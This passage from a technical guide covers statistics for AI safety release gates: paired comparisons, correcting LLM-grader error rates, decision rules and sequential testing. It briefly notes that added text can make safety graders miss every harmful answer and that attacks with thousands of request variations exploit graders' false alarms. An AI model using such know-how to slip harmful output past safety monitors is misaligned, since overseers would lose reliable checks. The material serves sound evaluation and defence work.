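A paired comparison subtracts the new version's verdict from the old one's on each prompt. The difference is 1 on ten prompts, −1 on one prompt and 0 on the other 289. The average is 9/300, or 3 points, whichever method the team uses. Only the standard error changes:

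Unpaired: √[(0.06 × 0.94 + 0.03 × 0.97)/300] = 1.69 points

Paired: √[((10 + 1)/300 − 0.03²)/300] = 1.09 points

The unpaired 95% interval for the improvement runs from −0.3 to 6.3 points, so the new version could be slightly worse. The paired interval runs from 0.9 to 5.1 points. Without pairing, the team would need about 2.4 times as many prompts for the same precision.

Pairing helps here because the versions failed on many of the same prompts. The variance of the difference is the sum of the two variances minus twice the covariance, which measures how far the two versions' verdicts rise and fall together. Miller calls paired differences a "free" reduction in variance, but the gain can disappear when defects are rare. If the old version's 18 failures and the new version's 9 had no prompts in common, the paired standard error would be 1.72 points, slightly larger than the unpaired one.

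The two versions differ on only 11 prompts, so even the paired normal interval is too narrow. The Bonett–Price formula that Arawjo recommends adds one to each of the two counts of disagreement and two to the number of prompts. This gives counts of 11 and 2 out of 302 and widens the interval to 0.7–5.3 points. McNemar's exact test uses only the disagreements. If each version were equally likely to fail on each of these prompts, a split at least as uneven as ten to one would occur 1.2% of the time.

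The saving in this example is typical of larger benchmarks. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, examined 40 comparisons from a public leaderboard and found that unpaired tests needed a median of 2.15 times as many prompts. The paper also gives a formula for planning a paired test. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of prompts is:

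n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × variance of the paired differences / (difference)²

If two versions disagree on 3% of prompts and their defect rates differ by one point, this comes to about 2,350 prompts.

Repeated measurements can narrow a paired interval further. For two models that each score about 50% on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang calculates that an unpaired comparison can detect a difference of about 11 points at the 5% level. Pairing lowers this to 8 points, and pairing combined with averaging many answers to each question lowers it to between 2 and 4. A safety team can do the same by averaging each version's verdicts on a prompt before subtracting them. If the prompts come in groups, the team then applies the clustered formula to the differences.

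## How do you correct a defect rate for the grader's own mistakes?

A team can measure how often its grader is wrong on answers that people have labeled, and use those error rates to estimate the true defect rate from the observed one. This removes the bias on average. But when defects are rare, the corrected rate can be less precise than the rate from a random sample of answers labeled by people.

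### Random mistakes raise a low defect rate

Suppose 0.5% of a model's answers are defective, and the grader misjudges 2% of defective answers and 2% of acceptable ones. Of 10,000 answers, 50 are defective, and the grader catches 49 of them. It also marks 199 of the 9,950 acceptable answers defective. The observed rate is 248 out of 10,000, or 2.48%, nearly five times the true rate. False alarms far outnumber misses because there are so many more acceptable answers than defective ones.

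The two kinds of mistake cancel out at just one true defect rate:

Break-even rate = (1 − specificity) / [(1 − specificity) + (1 − sensitivity)]

If a grader wrongly marks 2% of acceptable answers as defective and misses 30% of defective ones, its errors cancel out on average when the true defect rate is 6.25%. It overstates lower rates and understates higher ones.

Whether repetition helps depends on where the mistakes come from. If every call has an independent 2% chance of being wrong, a majority vote of three is wrong only when at least two calls are:

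3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³ = 0.12%

Taking the majority of the three verdicts lowers the observed rate to 0.62%, whereas averaging them would leave it at 2.48%. But if the grader misreads the same 2% of answers on every run, neither method changes the observed rate.

Real graders are closer to the second case. Their flip rates vary widely from answer to answer, whereas independent mistakes would give every answer the same flip rate of 3.9%.

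### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Rogan and Gladen published a correction for this problem in 1978, for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. The observed rate has two parts, the defects the grader catches and its false alarms:

Observed = true × sensitivity + (1 − true) × (1 − specificity)

Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives:

Observed = (1 − specificity) + true × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

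Solving for the true rate gives the correction:

True = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, this is (0.0248 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.98 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.0048/0.96, or 0.5%.

The denominator, called Youden's J, equals 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. Dividing by a small J magnifies every error in the numerator.

The correction recovers exactly 0.5% because the example assumes that the team knows both error rates. Suppose instead that the team estimates specificity from 200 answers that people consider acceptable. The grader wrongly marks four of them as defective, which happens to give the true specificity of 98%. The table shows how the corrected rate would change if that count were slightly different, with sensitivity kept at 98%.

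| Wrongly marked out of 200 | Estimated specificity | Corrected defect rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99% | 1.5% |
| 3 | 98.5% | 1.0% |
| 4 | 98% | 0.5% |
| 5 | 97.5% | −0.02% |
| 6 | 97% | −0.5% |

The corrected defect rate would fall to zero with one more false alarm among the labeled answers and would double with one fewer. The 95% Wilson interval for the false-alarm rate is 0.8% to 5.0%, so the data are compatible with any true defect rate from zero to about 1.7%.

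### Intervals that include calibration error

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a confidence interval that allows for this uncertainty. Let o be the observed rate on n prompts and t the corrected rate. The calibration set has a acceptable answers and d defective ones, and Se and Sp are the estimated sensitivity and specificity. Then:

Variance of t = [o(1−o)/n + (1−t)² × Sp(1−Sp)/a + t² × Se(1−Se)/d] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

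The three terms in the brackets come from the test prompts, the specificity estimate and the sensitivity estimate. The published interval also adds a few imaginary verdicts to each count, half right and half wrong, which makes it more reliable in small samples.

Suppose the calibration set has the 200 acceptable answers with four false alarms and 50 defective answers with one miss. With 10,000 test prompts, the corrected interval runs from 0% to 2.2%, and about 98% of the variance comes from the specificity estimate. The ordinary binomial interval for 248 flagged defects in 10,000 is much narrower, from 2.2% to 2.8%, but lies well above the true rate of 0.5%.

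Lee and colleagues found the same contrast in simulations that used a much weaker grader, 1,000 test items and 200 calibration labels. At all but a few rates, the ordinary interval almost never contained the true value. The corrected interval contained it about 95% of the time. On human votes from Chatbot Arena, the corrected interval contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of trials, depending on the model. It was 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

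A team can narrow the interval by choosing which answers to label. If both error rates are small, the best ratio is approximately:

Acceptable / defective labels = (1/o − 1) × √[(1 − specificity) / (1 − sensitivity)]

With an observed rate of 2.48% and equal error rates, the formula gives about 39 acceptable answers for every defective one. But it uses the observed rate in place of the true one, and at a true rate of 0.5%, the best ratio is closer to 200 to one. Lee and colleagues suggest estimating the error rates from a pilot of about ten answers of each kind, then using those estimates to divide the remaining labels. With 250 labels, moving from an even split to 240 acceptable and 10 defective answers reduces the standard error in the example from 1.3 to 0.95 points.

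The team can't choose the calibration answers based on the grader's verdict. If people label only the answers that the grader marked defective, they learn how many of those are actually defective, but not how many defective answers the grader missed.

### When human labels alone are better

A team that has human labels could also ignore the grader and report the defect rate in a random sample of labeled answers. Lee and colleagues worked out when this is more precise than correcting the grader's rate. The next table applies their formula to a grader that is equally accurate on defective and acceptable answers, assuming unlimited test prompts and a large calibration set drawn at random.

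| Grader's sensitivity and specificity | Lowest defect rate at which the correction is more precise |
|---|---|
| 99% | 1.0% |
| 98% | 2.2% |
| 95% | 6.3% |
| 90% | 17% |
| 85% | never |

At a defect rate of 0.5%, even the 99% grader is not accurate enough for the correction to beat having people label a random sample. To reach a standard error of 0.1 percentage points, the team needs about 21,000 labeled acceptable answers with the 98% grader, but only about 5,000 labeled answers in all with a random sample. Lee and colleagues tested seven graders on Chatbot Arena, and none was accurate enough for the correction to beat human labeling alone, although GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

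### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) corrects the grader's average without estimating sensitivity or specificity. People label a random sample of the answers, and the team subtracts the grader's mean error on that sample from its average on the rest.

Suppose people label 1,000 answers and find five defective, while the grader marks 25 of the same answers defective. The grader overstates the defect rate in this sample by 20/1,000, or 2 percentage points. If it marks 2.48% of another 10,000 answers defective, the PPI estimate of their defect rate is 2.48% − 2% = 0.48%.

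A refinement called PPI++ gives the grader an adjustable weight, λ (lambda):

Estimate = human rate on labeled answers + λ × (grader's rate on unlabeled answers − grader's rate on labeled answers)

Setting λ to 1 gives ordinary PPI, and setting it to 0 uses only the human labels. The best λ depends on how closely the grader's verdicts follow the human labels. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that in large samples PPI is more precise than Rogan–Gladen for any imperfect grader that is better than chance. For yes/no verdicts, PPI++ with the best λ is at least as precise as either, and no standard method can be more precise without further assumptions.

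The advantage is much larger when defects are rare. The table applies their variance formulas to the 98% grader, with 1,000 labeled answers and 10,000 unlabeled ones.

| Method | Standard error at a 0.5% defect rate | Standard error at a 20% defect rate |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 0.22 points | 1.26 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | 0.49 points | 0.63 points |
| PPI | 0.47 points | 0.60 points |
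| PPI++ with the best λ | 0.20 points | 0.56 points |

At a defect rate of 20%, adding the grader's verdicts cuts the standard error by more than half. At 0.5%, the best λ is only 0.18, and 10,000 grader verdicts add very little to the human labels.

Chen and colleagues also compared the methods on human votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other models, with labels for 10% of the roughly 400 to 500 comparisons per pair. The 90% intervals from PPI++ were 27 to 30 points wide on average, while those from Rogan–Gladen were 76 to 96, which made them almost uninformative. But the graders were weak, with J between 0.14 and 0.46. Rogan–Gladen would come much closer to PPI++ with a grader as accurate as the one in the 20% column.

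Lee and colleagues still prefer Rogan–Gladen because it works even when the calibration and test sets have different shares of defects. Suppose a team calibrates the 98% grader on a set that is half defective. Misses and false alarms cancel there, so the mean error is zero and PPI leaves the observed 2.48% uncorrected. Rogan–Gladen still gives 0.5%, provided the grader's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both sets. PPI++ is therefore better if the calibration labels come from a random sample of the answers under test, and Rogan–Gladen is safer if they come from an older collection rich in defects.

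For rare defects, people can also check every answer that the grader flags. In the example, they would label the 248 flagged answers and a random sample of 752 from the other 9,752. The flagged answers include 49 real defects, or 0.49% of all answers. If the random sample contains none, the defect rate among unflagged answers is below about 0.4% by the rule of three. The rate for the whole set is then between 0.49% and about 0.9%. This interval is much narrower than one from 0% to 2.2%, but it takes 1,000 labels instead of 250.

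### Limiting the error rates to plausible values

With few labels, a correction can produce an implausible estimate of the grader's sensitivity or false-alarm rate. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with constrained maximum likelihood. The method finds the defect rate, sensitivity and false-alarm rate that together make the observed counts most probable, while keeping the last two within ranges calculated from the labeled answers. By default, each range contains the true rate with 75% probability, given the labels.

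The limits add a small bias but lower the variance. When Shen and colleagues estimated how often Alpaca-7B gave unsafe answers, the method's mean squared error was about 9% lower than that of the best existing methods, roughly the same improvement as having 10% more labels. A version that groups answers by the grader's confidence and estimates separate error rates for each group reduced the squared error by more than 30% when labels were scarce.

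A wrong limit on the false-alarm rate biases the result most. At a defect rate of 0.5%, an error in the assumed false-alarm rate biases the result 199 times as much as an equal error in the assumed sensitivity. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) bases a test for certifying a model on the same two rates.

### When calibration does not carry over

Every method that reuses old labels assumes that the grader makes mistakes at the same rates on the new answers. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour et al., 2025) tested this assumption by changing only the style of the answers. A language model rewrote 50 harmful and 50 harmless answers in several styles, and people labeled the new versions. The human labels hardly changed, but the verdicts of four open safety graders did. The table shows the effect of a storytelling style.

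| Grader | Harmful answers missed, before and after | Harmless answers flagged, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% → 36% | 22% → 14% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% → 70% | 10% → 4% |
| WildGuard | 2% → 12% | 12% → 6% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% → 2% | 12% → 18% |

Each percentage is based on 50 answers, so the smaller changes could be due to chance. But the HarmBench classifier missed 12 more answers, and a change of that size can make the corrected rate badly wrong. Suppose a model has a true defect rate of 5% and answers in a storytelling style. The HarmBench classifier would mark 16.5% of its answers defective. Applying Rogan–Gladen with the original error rates gives −8%, which a team would report as zero. Eiras and colleagues also found that deliberately adding text to an answer could make some graders miss every harmful one.

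*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) describes a larger test, with 6,642 human labels. The researchers used five attack methods to draw harmful answers from four open models, and compared the labels with the verdicts of four safety graders. On sets with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, many of the graders' results were close to chance. The results also varied with the combination of model and attack. For harmful requests with no added attack, the HarmBench classifier was right 45% of the time on Llama 3.1 8B's answers and 58% on those of a larger Gemma model.

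These accuracies don't describe all the answers a gate would grade, because people labeled only answers that another grader, StrongREJECT, had already flagged as harmful. That left out most of the obvious refusals. Some of the disagreement may also be about definitions, because the labelers counted partial compliance with heavy caveats as harmful. But the sample clearly shows the problem of false alarms, since people considered only 1,437 of the flagged answers (22%) harmful.

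False alarms matter most for attacks that make many attempts. One of the five methods tries up to 10,000 variations of a request and counts as successful if the grader flags any answer. In one comparison, each attack's success rate was corrected by multiplying it by the share of flagged answers that were really harmful. The method with up to 10,000 attempts had the highest success rate before the correction and the lowest after it. The correction removes false alarms but does not account for harmful answers the grader missed, which the study did not measure.

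A team can recalibrate the grader for each target model and type of attack. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) checked its grader in each setting by having a person label 185 answers in English, Chinese and a mixture of the two, without seeing the grader's verdicts. Agreement on unsafe answers was high, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) of 0.86, and the study concludes that agreement was stable across the three forms. So calibration sometimes carries over, although 55 to 75 labels per form can reveal only large changes.

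The reply is right in principle, but it takes a lot of labeling. Four models and five attacks make 20 settings, so 200 labels for each would total 4,000. Even then, each specificity estimate would be as uncertain as the one in the 200-answer example. New labels also can't make up for a grader that performs near chance. An accuracy of 58% on a balanced set gives a J of 0.16, so the correction multiplies the sampling error by about six. At 45%, J is negative and the formula no longer makes sense.

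Reusing one calibration is especially risky when comparing models. Suppose version A has a 4% defect rate and version B has 5%. The grader catches 90% of defects in both, but it wrongly marks 2% of A's acceptable answers as defective and only 0.5% of B's. The observed rates are then 5.5% for A and 5.0% for B. A shared correction applies the same formula to both, so A still looks worse, and dividing by J widens the gap.

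Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a reversal of this kind in real data. Two graders marked answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. In biology, one grader's J was 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's, and using a shared calibration could lead to a confident but wrong conclusion about which model was more accurate. Fiedler recommends estimating J separately for each model and sharing a calibration only if the difference is small compared with its uncertainty. This check requires labels for every model, which reduces the saving from sharing.

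Calibration can also become outdated when the safety rule changes. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini et al., 2026) tested 13 graders and found that they seldom changed their verdicts when the instructions defined safety differently from the graders' built-in standard. If a team tightens its rule, human labelers will apply the new rule, but the grader may keep applying something close to the old one, which would lower its sensitivity.

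### Disagreement among people

All of these corrections treat the human labels as correct. Lee and colleagues assume that people agree or have a fixed procedure for settling disputes. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the researchers reviewed 90 of the hired workers' labels and agreed with 95% of them on whether the answer was harmful. That is good agreement for a subjective task, but the 5% disagreement is ten times as large as a defect rate of 0.5%.

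Human labelers' mistakes can also inflate a low defect rate. If labelers wrongly mark 1% of acceptable answers defective and miss 1% of defects, a true rate of 0.5% becomes about 1.5% in their labels, and even a perfect correction of the grader against those labels will give 1.5%. Having a second person review every answer labeled defective removes many of these false alarms, but the reviewer should also see a sample of the answers labeled acceptable, because reviewing only those labeled defective can only lower the rate.

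The UK AI Security Institute has proposed a method that includes disagreement among people in the analysis. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, describe a Bayesian regression that estimates the quality of the target models and the habits of the graders together. For yes/no verdicts, a model of this type can take the form:

Log-odds of "defective" = baseline + grader + target model + (grader × target model) + item

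The log-odds of a probability p is the natural logarithm of p/(1−p). The grader term measures how strict each grader is in general. If people mark 2% of a model's answers defective, a grader that is 0.7 higher on this scale will mark about 4%. The product term shows whether a grader is stricter or more lenient toward one target model, such as one from its own family. A shared calibration fails when this happens.

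The model can give each human grader their own level of strictness. It assumes that these levels vary around a common human average, so someone who labeled only a few answers has little influence on the result. It can also separate random disagreement from consistent differences in strictness. In one simulated example, Krippendorff's alpha was below zero, which suggests that the graders hardly agreed. After Dubois and colleagues removed each grader's average strictness, alpha rose substantially, so most of the disagreement had come from some graders scoring consistently higher than others.

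UK AISI's *LLM judges on trial* explains the method for a general audience and notes that it works for pass/fail verdicts, rating scales and counts of mistakes. The published examples illustrate the analysis using only simulated data, so they don't show how well it performs on real safety labels. The method needs as much evidence as the simpler corrections. With four false alarms among 200 acceptable answers, the grader's strictness remains very uncertain unless the team adds reliable information from earlier evaluations.

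## What rule should a gate follow when its metric is noisy?

If releasing an unsafe model would do much more harm than delaying a safe one, a gate should pass a model only when the upper confidence bound on its defect rate is under the limit. If the two errors are about equally harmful, the gate can compare the observed rate with the limit. The confidence-bound rule blocks many good models when the test is small, so a team that adopts it needs a large test or a planned second round for unclear results.

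### Four rules on the same 300 answers

Suppose the limit is a 2% defect rate and the grader marks three of the new version's 300 answers to new prompts defective, a rate of 1%. The previous version had two defective answers on the same prompts, and both versions failed on one of the prompts.

Under the simple rule, the model passes because 1% is below 2%. JCGM (2012), the joint committee that writes international measurement guides, also calls this rule "shared risk", because the producer and the user both bear the consequences of a wrong decision. For a result very close to the limit, the chance of a wrong decision is about 50%. UKAS's *LAB 48 Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2023), guidance from the UK's accreditation body, says that simple acceptance criteria alone cannot define a valid decision rule.

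The strict rule requires the one-sided 95% upper bound on the defect rate to be under the limit. For three defects in 300 prompts, the exact bound is 2.6%, so the model fails. With 300 prompts, a model passes only if it has at most one defect. The burden of proof is on the developer, because an unclear result blocks the release.

The hold rule adds a third outcome. The model passes if the upper bound is under the limit, fails if the lower bound is over it, and is held otherwise. In this example, two to ten defects mean a hold, which leads to extra work for reviewers or a second test. ILAC's *Guidelines on Decision Rules and Statements of Conformity* (2019), written for testing laboratories, split the middle zone into "conditional pass" and "conditional fail", depending on which side of the limit the result falls. Three defects would be a conditional pass. ILAC expects the parties to agree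 on the rule before anyone measures, since the same result can pass or fail depending on the width of the margin.

The no-worsening rule compares the new version with the previous one. The observed rate rose by 0.3 percentage points, so the new version passes if the team allows an increase of up to one point and looks only at the observed difference. The new version fails if the team has to show that the true increase is less than one point, because the upper bound on the increase is about 1.5 points by the Bonett–Price formula.

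The next table shows the drawbacks of the first three rules at different true defect rates, assuming unrelated prompts and a grader that makes no mistakes. The hold rule passes a model exactly as often as the strict rule.

| True defect rate | Simple rule passes | Strict rule passes | Hold rule holds | Hold rule fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 99.9% | 56% | 44% | 0% |
| 1% | 97% | 20% | 80% | 0% |
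| 2% | 61% | 2% | 94% | 4% |
| 3% | 20% | 0.1% | 71% | 29% |
| 4% | 4% | 0% | 34% | 66% |

The simple rule's figures come from the earlier operating characteristic curve. The strict rule almost never passes a model with a 3% defect rate, but it wrongly fails four in five models with a 1% rate. The hold rule avoids most errors of both kinds by postponing the decision, which helps only if the team has a way to resolve a hold.

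### How many prompts does a strict bound need?

To show with 95% confidence that a defect rate is below 1%, a team needs 299 prompts with no defects or 473 with at most one. Under each plan in the next table, a model with a true defect rate of exactly 1% has at most a 5% chance of passing, but the plans differ in how likely a better model is to pass.

| Defects allowed | Prompts | Chance of passing at a 0.5% rate | Chance of passing at a 0.1% rate |
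|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 32% | 92% |
| 5 | 1,049 | 57% | 99.9% |
| 10 | 1,693 | 77% | over 99.9% |
| 22 | about 3,140 | 95% | over 99.9% |

The 299-prompt plan uses the fewest prompts, but it blocks 78% of models whose defect rate is half the limit. The plan with about 3,140 prompts blocks only 5% of those models, and it blocks bad models just as reliably. *CORE-RL* (2026) describes the same relationship for software agents trained by trial and error. About 45 trial runs without a failure are enough to show a failure rate below 5% with 90% confidence, but the number of runs needed grows rapidly as the observed rate approaches the limit.

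These figures assume a perfect grader. If the grader wrongly marks 1% of acceptable answers defective, even a model with no defects passes the 299-prompt plan only 5% of the time. Missed defects raise the pass rate. If the grader catches 70% of defects and raises no false alarms, a model with a true defect rate of 1% passes 12% of the time instead of 5%, and the team would need 427 answers with none marked defective to bring that back to 5%.

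### A strict test for an imperfect grader

*Noisy but Valid* builds a strict rule that allows for these mistakes. It starts from the hypothesis that the model's true defect rate is at or above the limit, and it certifies the model only if the data contradict that hypothesis. The team proceeds as follows:

1. People label a small random sample of answers, and the grader marks the same answers.
2. The team estimates the grader's sensitivity, Se, and its false-alarm rate, F.
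3. It converts the limit L on the true rate into the rate the grader would report for a model exactly at that limit: o = F + (Se − F) × L.
4. It lowers this calibrated limit by a safety margin.
5. The grader marks a large second set of answers, and the model passes if the observed rate is below the lowered limit.

With n answers in the large set, and d defective and a acceptable answers among the human labels, the passing threshold for 95% confidence is:

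o − 1.645 × √[o(1−o)/n + L² × Se(1−Se)/d + (1−L)² × F(1−F)/a]

The three terms under the root are the same as those in Lee and colleagues' corrected interval. With fewer human labels, the last two terms grow and the threshold becomes stricter.

Suppose the limit on the defect rate is 5%, the grader grades 10,000 answers, and people label 500, of which 15 are defective. If the grader catches 95% of defects and raises false alarms on 1% of acceptable answers, the calibrated limit is 1% + 94% × 5% = 5.7%. The margin is 0.9 points, so the model passes if the grader marks fewer than 4.8% of the answers defective. The next table applies the paper's formulas to a good model with a true defect rate of 3%.

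| Evidence | Sensitivity | False-alarm rate | Observed rate must be below | Chance of certifying the 3% model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 human labels alone | | | 3.4% | 70% |
| Labels and a strong grader | 95% | 1% | 4.8% | 96% |
| Labels and a middling grader | 90% | 5% | 7.5% | 49% |
| Labels and a weak grader | 80% | 10% | 11.1% | 25% |

A weak grader therefore makes the gate block good models, while the chance of certifying a bad one stays near 5%. With the middling or weak grader, the team would do better to ignore the 10,000 verdicts and use the human labels alone. Most of the loss comes from having to estimate the grader's error rates. If the team knew the middling grader's rates exactly, it would certify the 3% model almost every time. The paper calls the difference between the results with known and estimated rates the "oracle gap".

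The guarantee against false passes is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. The theorem caps the chance of a false pass at the chosen level, such as 5%, plus error terms that shrink as the data sets grow. The paper says its normal approximation may be imprecise when calibration sets are very small or failures are rare. For example, if the grader raises no false alarms on the labeled answers, the formula treats the false-alarm rate as exactly zero and drops the part of the margin that covers uncertainty in that rate. The paper suggests using exact Clopper–Pearson bounds in such cases.

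In experiments on toxic comments, hate speech and the safety of Alpaca-7B's answers, the method in *Noisy but Valid* kept false passes near the intended 5%. Tests based on prediction-powered inference often certified more good models than it did, especially with poor graders. The method's main advantage is that its formula shows which of the grader's error rates is making models harder to certify. The team should choose its grader using separate data, since picking the one that looks best on the calibration set would bias the test.

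### Comparing a version with the previous one

*AGO AI Quality Gate* uses a probabilistic no-worsening rule. The gate sorts test items into groups and models each group's pass rate with the beta distribution used earlier for the Bayesian interval. It then draws many plausible pass rates for the old and new versions and weights the groups. The regression risk is the share of draws in which the new version is worse by more than three points.

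The statistical comparison blocks the new version if the risk is 80% or more. Below that, it sends the version to manual review if the risk is at least 50% by default, or 40% in a stricter profile, and otherwise promotes it. The full gate also returns "not evaluable" when the evidence is missing.

The developers simulated the stricter profile 1,000 times at each of five test sizes, from 20 to 200 items. The old version's pass rates were 80% to 90%, depending on the group, and the new version was five points worse, unchanged, or five points better. They compared the results with a simple rule that promoted any version whose observed pass rate was at most three points below the old version's. AGO promoted 22.2% to 35.1% of the worse versions, while the simple rule promoted 29.3% to 41.8%.

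The next table gives the results for 200 items. The last column adds a calculation for a strict rule that promotes a version only if the 95% bound on how much it got worse is under three points.

| New version | Simple rule promotes | AGO promotes | AGO sends to review | AGO blocks | Strict rule would promote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five points worse | 29.3% | 22.2% | 41.6% | 36.2% | about 1% |
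| Unchanged | 82.1% | 76.2% | 21.1% | 2.7% | about 22% |
| Five points better | 99.8% | 99.4% | 0.6% | 0% | about 82% |

AGO's protection requires extra reviews. At 200 items, it stops 23.8% of unchanged versions, compared with 17.9% under the simple rule, and at 20 items it stops nearly half. The improvement is modest because AGO still promotes a version even when the estimated chance of a meaningful worsening is 39%. The default profile promoted 29.8% to 43.9% of the worse versions, which can be no better than the simple rule. The simulation used correct pass and fail results, so it doesn't include grader error.

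AGO treats the two runs as independent, although they use the same prompts. A paired comparison would need fewer prompts. If two equally good versions disagree on 2% of prompts, a team needs about 1,240 prompts for an 80% chance of showing that the new version is less than one percentage point worse. Kaur (2026) calculates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that an unpaired comparison needs about 3,679 prompts per version to detect a fall in the defect rate from 1% to 0.5%.

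A no-worsening rule also requires using the same grader for the old and new models. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) tested five updates to models that score essays, and none of the updated graders passed a test of equivalence with its predecessor. A team that changes its grader should therefore grade the old model's answers again with the new grader.

Even an unchanged grader can be biased toward one version. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) compared three graders' verdicts on 20 pairs of coding-agent versions with the results of running the code's tests. In 32 of the 60 comparisons, the grader's error rates differed detectably between the two versions. In eight, the verdicts alone indicated an upgrade that the test results did not establish. The graders were more likely to accept failed work from more capable agents. If safety graders behave the same way, a no-worsening rule will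 be too lenient on more capable new versions. Correcting the new version's score with error rates measured on the old one increased the average error of the comparison from 3.8 to 19.5 points. This supports Fiedler's advice to calibrate separately for each model.

If a gate allows each release to be one point worse than the last, results could worsen by five points over five releases, so the gate also needs an absolute limit.

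### Stopping early

A team can save money by checking the results as they arrive and stopping when the answer is clear. But an ordinary 95% test allows for only one check. If a team looks ten times and stops at the first significant result, the chance of a false finding rises from 5% to about 19%.

Sequential tests keep repeated looks at the results from inflating the false-positive rate by requiring stronger evidence at each look. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) uses the Pocock method, which applies the same raised threshold every time. For ten looks, a difference has to exceed about 2.56 standard errors, compared with 1.96 for a single look. The team can stop when the score is clearly above or below a limit, when two models are close enough to count as equivalent, or when a useful result has become unlikely.

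On a public leaderboard of models that read images and text, the method used 63% of the examples on average to decide whether a new model was at least two points better than an old one. Pairs less than 1.2 points apart typically needed the whole benchmark. The method assumes that results are independent and roughly normally distributed, and that the number of times they are checked is fixed in advance. The normal assumption is poor when a test yields only a few defects.

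An e-process avoids the last two assumptions. It is a running measure of evidence against a hypothesis, and its expected value cannot grow if that hypothesis is true. *CELEUS* (2026) explains that if a team rejects the hypothesis once the measure reaches 1/α, the probability of ever rejecting a true hypothesis is at most α, however often the team checks. For 95% confidence, the threshold is 20.

Suppose a team is testing the hypothesis that the defect rate is 1% or more, and hopes to show that the rate is near 0.5%. The evidence starts at 1. Each acceptable answer multiplies it by 0.995/0.99, or about 1.005, and each defective one multiplies it by 0.005/0.01, or one half. At a true rate of 1%, the average multiplier is 0.99 × (0.995/0.99) + 0.01 × 0.5 = 1, so the evidence does not grow on average.

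A model with no defects reaches the required evidence score of 20 after 595 prompts, about twice as many as the fixed plan needs. Each defect adds about 138 prompts. A model with a true defect rate of 0.5% needs about 1,940 prompts on average, and it will eventually pass if the team keeps testing. If the team sets the target rate at 0.1% instead of 0.5%, a clean run needs only 332 prompts, but each defect cuts the evidence score to a tenth, and a model with a true rate of 0.5% passes only about half the time. The team should therefore choose the target rate and a maximum number of prompts before the test, and hold the model if it hasn't passed by that limit.

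*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) extends this approach to audits in which the tester chooses prompts based on earlier results, as in red-teaming, where testers try to make a model misbehave.

Bayesian stopping rules offer a different guarantee. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) relies on the principle that a posterior distribution means the same thing regardless of why the team stopped testing. This requires that the prompts come in random order and that the model doesn't change during the test. Even then, the method doesn't cap how often a model exactly at the limit would pass. If a team keeps testing until the posterior gives a 95% chance that the rate is under the limit, such a model can pass far more than 5% of the time.

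### Retries and several metrics

Accepting any pass in three attempts raised one failing model's chance of release from 34% to 72% in an earlier example. A retry is safe if the team plans it in advance and counts all the evidence. *Statistical methods*, an ISO guideline on conformity, describes a two-stage assessment of this kind. For a 2% limit, a gate could work as follows:

1. Test 300 prompts. Pass the model with at most one defect, and fail it with 11 or more.
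2. Otherwise, test 600 new prompts and add the counts. Pass the model if all 900 prompts produced at most ten defects.

Over both stages, a model at the 2% limit passes about 4% of the time, a model with a 1% rate passes 72% of the time, and a model with a 0.5% rate passes about 99% of the time. If the strict rule stopped at 300 prompts, the 1% model would pass 20% of the time. The test uses an average of about 780 prompts for the 1% model and 570 for the 0.5% model. Grading the same 300 answers again would not replace the new prompts.

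When a model must pass several checks, each at 95% confidence, a model over the limit on any one of them has at most a 5% chance of passing the gate. The team therefore needs no further correction against false passes, but the chance of a false fail grows with each added check. A model with a 0.1% defect rate in each of 12 harm categories would pass 12 separate 299-prompt tests only 3% of the time. For a good model to have a 90% chance of passing all 12, it must pass each independent check about 99.1% of the time, which requires more prompts per category.

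Correcting for multiple tests matters when a gate blocks a release if any one of many metrics worsens significantly. With 20 independent metrics, testing each at the 0.25% level instead of 5% lowers an unchanged model's chance of a false alarm from 64% to about 5%, but makes each test less sensitive to real harm. A team can reserve blocking for the most serious checks. In *AGO AI Quality Gate*, critical failures on a fixed list, such as leaked secrets, block a release even if someone has set the relevant metric to report only.

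### How rare a harm can a finite test rule out?

A test that finds no harmful answers is weak evidence of safety when the harm is rare. Kaur calculates how often a model with a given true rate of harmful answers would produce none.

| True rate of harm | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 59% | 12% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
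| 0.01% | 95% | 81% | 37% | under 0.1% |
| 0.001% | 99.5% | 98% | 90% | 37% |

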